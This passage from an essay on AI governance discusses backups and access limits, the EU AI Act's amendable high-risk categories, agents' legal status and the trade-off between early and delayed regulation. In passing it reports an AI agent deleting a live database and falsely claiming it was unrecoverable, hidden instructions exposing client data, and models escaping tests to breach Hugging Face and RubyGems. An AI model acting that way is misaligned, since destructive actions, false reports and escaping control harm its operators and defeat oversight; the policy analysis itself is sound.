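A company can instead protect the things a new use might damage. In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a company's live database and wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data, but the software platform's ordinary rollback feature restored it. Whoever built that feature did not have to foresee that an AI system would ignore instructions and delete a database. A good backup would help just as much after a fire or an employee's mistake.

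Protecting the target of an attack still works when a model's weights are public, because it doesn't depend on controlling the model. A bank that confirms large transfers by calling a known number gets some protection whether a fraudster uses a commercial chatbot, a downloaded model or no AI at all.

Storing copies is fairly cheap, but restricting access makes an agent less useful. If the accountant's agent can open only one client's folder at a time, a hidden instruction can expose only that client's data, but the agent cannot compare two clients' invoices. People also tend to remove restrictions that slow them down, as many experienced users of Claude Code did with approvals.

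Backups can restore lost data, but not the secrecy of stolen data or a person's health. Someone also has to know what needs protecting, and the doctors who prescribed DES during pregnancy did not know that it could harm the child. Access limits also seem unlikely to protect a lonely person from becoming dependent on a chatbot. When money is short, it makes sense to first protect what nobody could restore, such as confidential records and the controls of dangerous equipment.

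### Rules that can change: the EU AI Act

Lawmakers who expect to misjudge future uses can make their rules easier to amend. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by intended purpose, meaning the use a provider describes in its instructions and marketing. This works reasonably well for software that ranks job applicants, but badly for a model that can also write poetry and manage a mailbox, because its provider may not have any one purpose in mind.

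EU governments began drafting provisions for general-purpose AI systems in late 2021, and the subject became much more prominent after ChatGPT appeared a year later. The final AI Act, in force since August 2024, kept the categories based on purpose and added separate duties for general-purpose models. Lawmakers could add these duties fairly easily because they were still negotiating. If they had passed the Act in 2022, they would probably have needed to amend it almost at once.

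*The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025) criticizes the Act's categories for resting on the assumption that people can define and contain risk in advance. The Act bans some practices outright and places strict requirements on "high-risk" uses. Some high-risk uses are in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Annex III lists the rest, which are specific uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The Act does, however, include ways to change its categories.

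| Change | Who decides | Scheduled review |
|---|---|---|
| Add a high-risk use within one of the eight areas | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council of national governments objects within three months, or six if either extends the period | Every year |
| Add a new area | Parliament and the Council, through new legislation | By August 2028, then every four years |
| Ban another practice | Parliament and the Council, through new legislation | Every year |

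Under Article 7 of the Act, the Commission can add a use only if its risk is at least equal to that of uses already on the list. The Commission must consider how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it and whether its results are "easily corrigible or reversible". The last factor is close to Collingridge's test. The Commission may not treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible.

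The European Commission's first annual review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026), draws on 3,791 incidents from the OECD's database, a public consultation and the views of national governments. It proposes no additions to the high-risk list and does not discuss AI agents. The incident data ends in May 2025, so it could not have included the spread of always-on agents in 2026.

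The Commission also limited its detailed analysis to harm that had occurred or was reasonably likely to occur, leaving out hypothetical incidents. This is a sensible way to avoid regulating rumors, but it excludes uses that do not exist yet. Even familiar uses can be missing from the list. When one government asked whether self-help chatbots should count as high-risk, the Commission replied that most of them did not match any listed use, and it decided to collect more evidence.

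The review found that the bans did not cover AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Parliament and the Council added a ban on these systems in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and it took effect on December 2. It applies to systems intended to produce such images. It also applies to any other system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them, if its provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. Because the ban describes a harm rather than a product, it should cover websites, chatbots and agents alike.

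The ban started a little over a year after the Commission proposed the amending law in November 2025. That is quick for EU legislation, but journalists had reported on sexual deepfakes in 2017, and the original Act, adopted in 2024, did not ban them. Most of the delay came before the proposal, so a faster amendment procedure would have made little difference.

Rules that are easy to tighten are also easy to loosen or postpone. The same amending law delayed the requirements for uses on the high-risk list by 16 months, to December 2027, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Frequent changes also make it hard for companies to plan, and no amendment can retrieve a model that people have already downloaded.

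### Where agents stand

An always-on agent can fall under the Act as a system or through the general-purpose model it runs on. As a system, it is high-risk only if its use is on the list. An agent sold for screening job applicants would probably qualify, although the requirements do not apply until December 2027. The accountant's agent, sold as a general office assistant, probably would not, even though it can read hundreds of people's tax records. The July law mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that describe what certification bodies are competent to assess, under "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes".

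The EU's rules for models go further, requiring providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. Since August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In September, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place", according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

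Lawyers are less sure about models still in testing, such as those that broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Commission says its rules apply from the start of a model's main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is essentially product legislation, built around when a company puts something on the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin noted that a company could respond to a restriction by shutting down one model and switching to another. He suggested that regulators clarify what they can require, which might include cutting off a model's internet access until its maker fixes the problem.

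Enforcement also depends on finding out what happened. Soares reports that OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Even a well-staffed office would struggle to keep up with some products. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a new high-risk use, which is more than twice the time between Moltbook's opening and its sale to Meta.

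### Acting early or waiting

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) describes an "evidence dilemma" that resembles Collingridge's but puts more weight on the danger that an early measure will be useless and hard to remove. A mild example is the AI Act's requirement, from February 2025, that companies that provide or use AI ensure their staff understand it well enough. The EU later concluded that this was a burden, particularly for small companies, and in July 2026 it reduced the duty to taking measures that support such learning. If the original rule was a mistake, companies had about 18 months of extra training and paperwork because of it.

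The better choice depends largely on which mistake would be easier to undo. Governments that delayed restricting CFCs could not undo their mistake with a later ban, because the gas released in the meantime lasts so long. A developer unsure whether a model is dangerous can keep it on its own servers for six months and then publish the weights, but it cannot take the weights back after publishing them. Waiting has real drawbacks, since researchers could not study the model freely and hospitals could not run it privately during those months, but the developer can end them at any time by publishing the weights.

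A worthwhile precaution may look wasteful most of the time. If a precaution costs $2 million a year and removes a 1 percent annual chance of a $500 million loss, it saves $5 million a year on average, even though in 99 years out of 100 nothing would have happened without it. If the true chance is 0.3 percent, the average saving is only $1.5 million and the precaution is not worth it. For a use that does not exist yet, nobody can tell 1 percent from 0.3 percent. This uncertainty favors precautions that are cheap, easy to remove or useful for other reasons, as backups are. The case for expensive precautions is weaker, unless the possible harm is both very large and permanent.

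Officials also tend to receive the evidence on each side at different times. Companies notice the cost of a rule immediately and employ people to object to it. The Commission's 2025 consultation on high-risk AI drew responses from 150 companies and 56 civil society groups. People whose records are in someone else's mailbox have no reason to respond until something goes wrong. An expiry date on an early measure would force officials to review the evidence again, but they would have to remember that an absence of harm can mean the measure is working.
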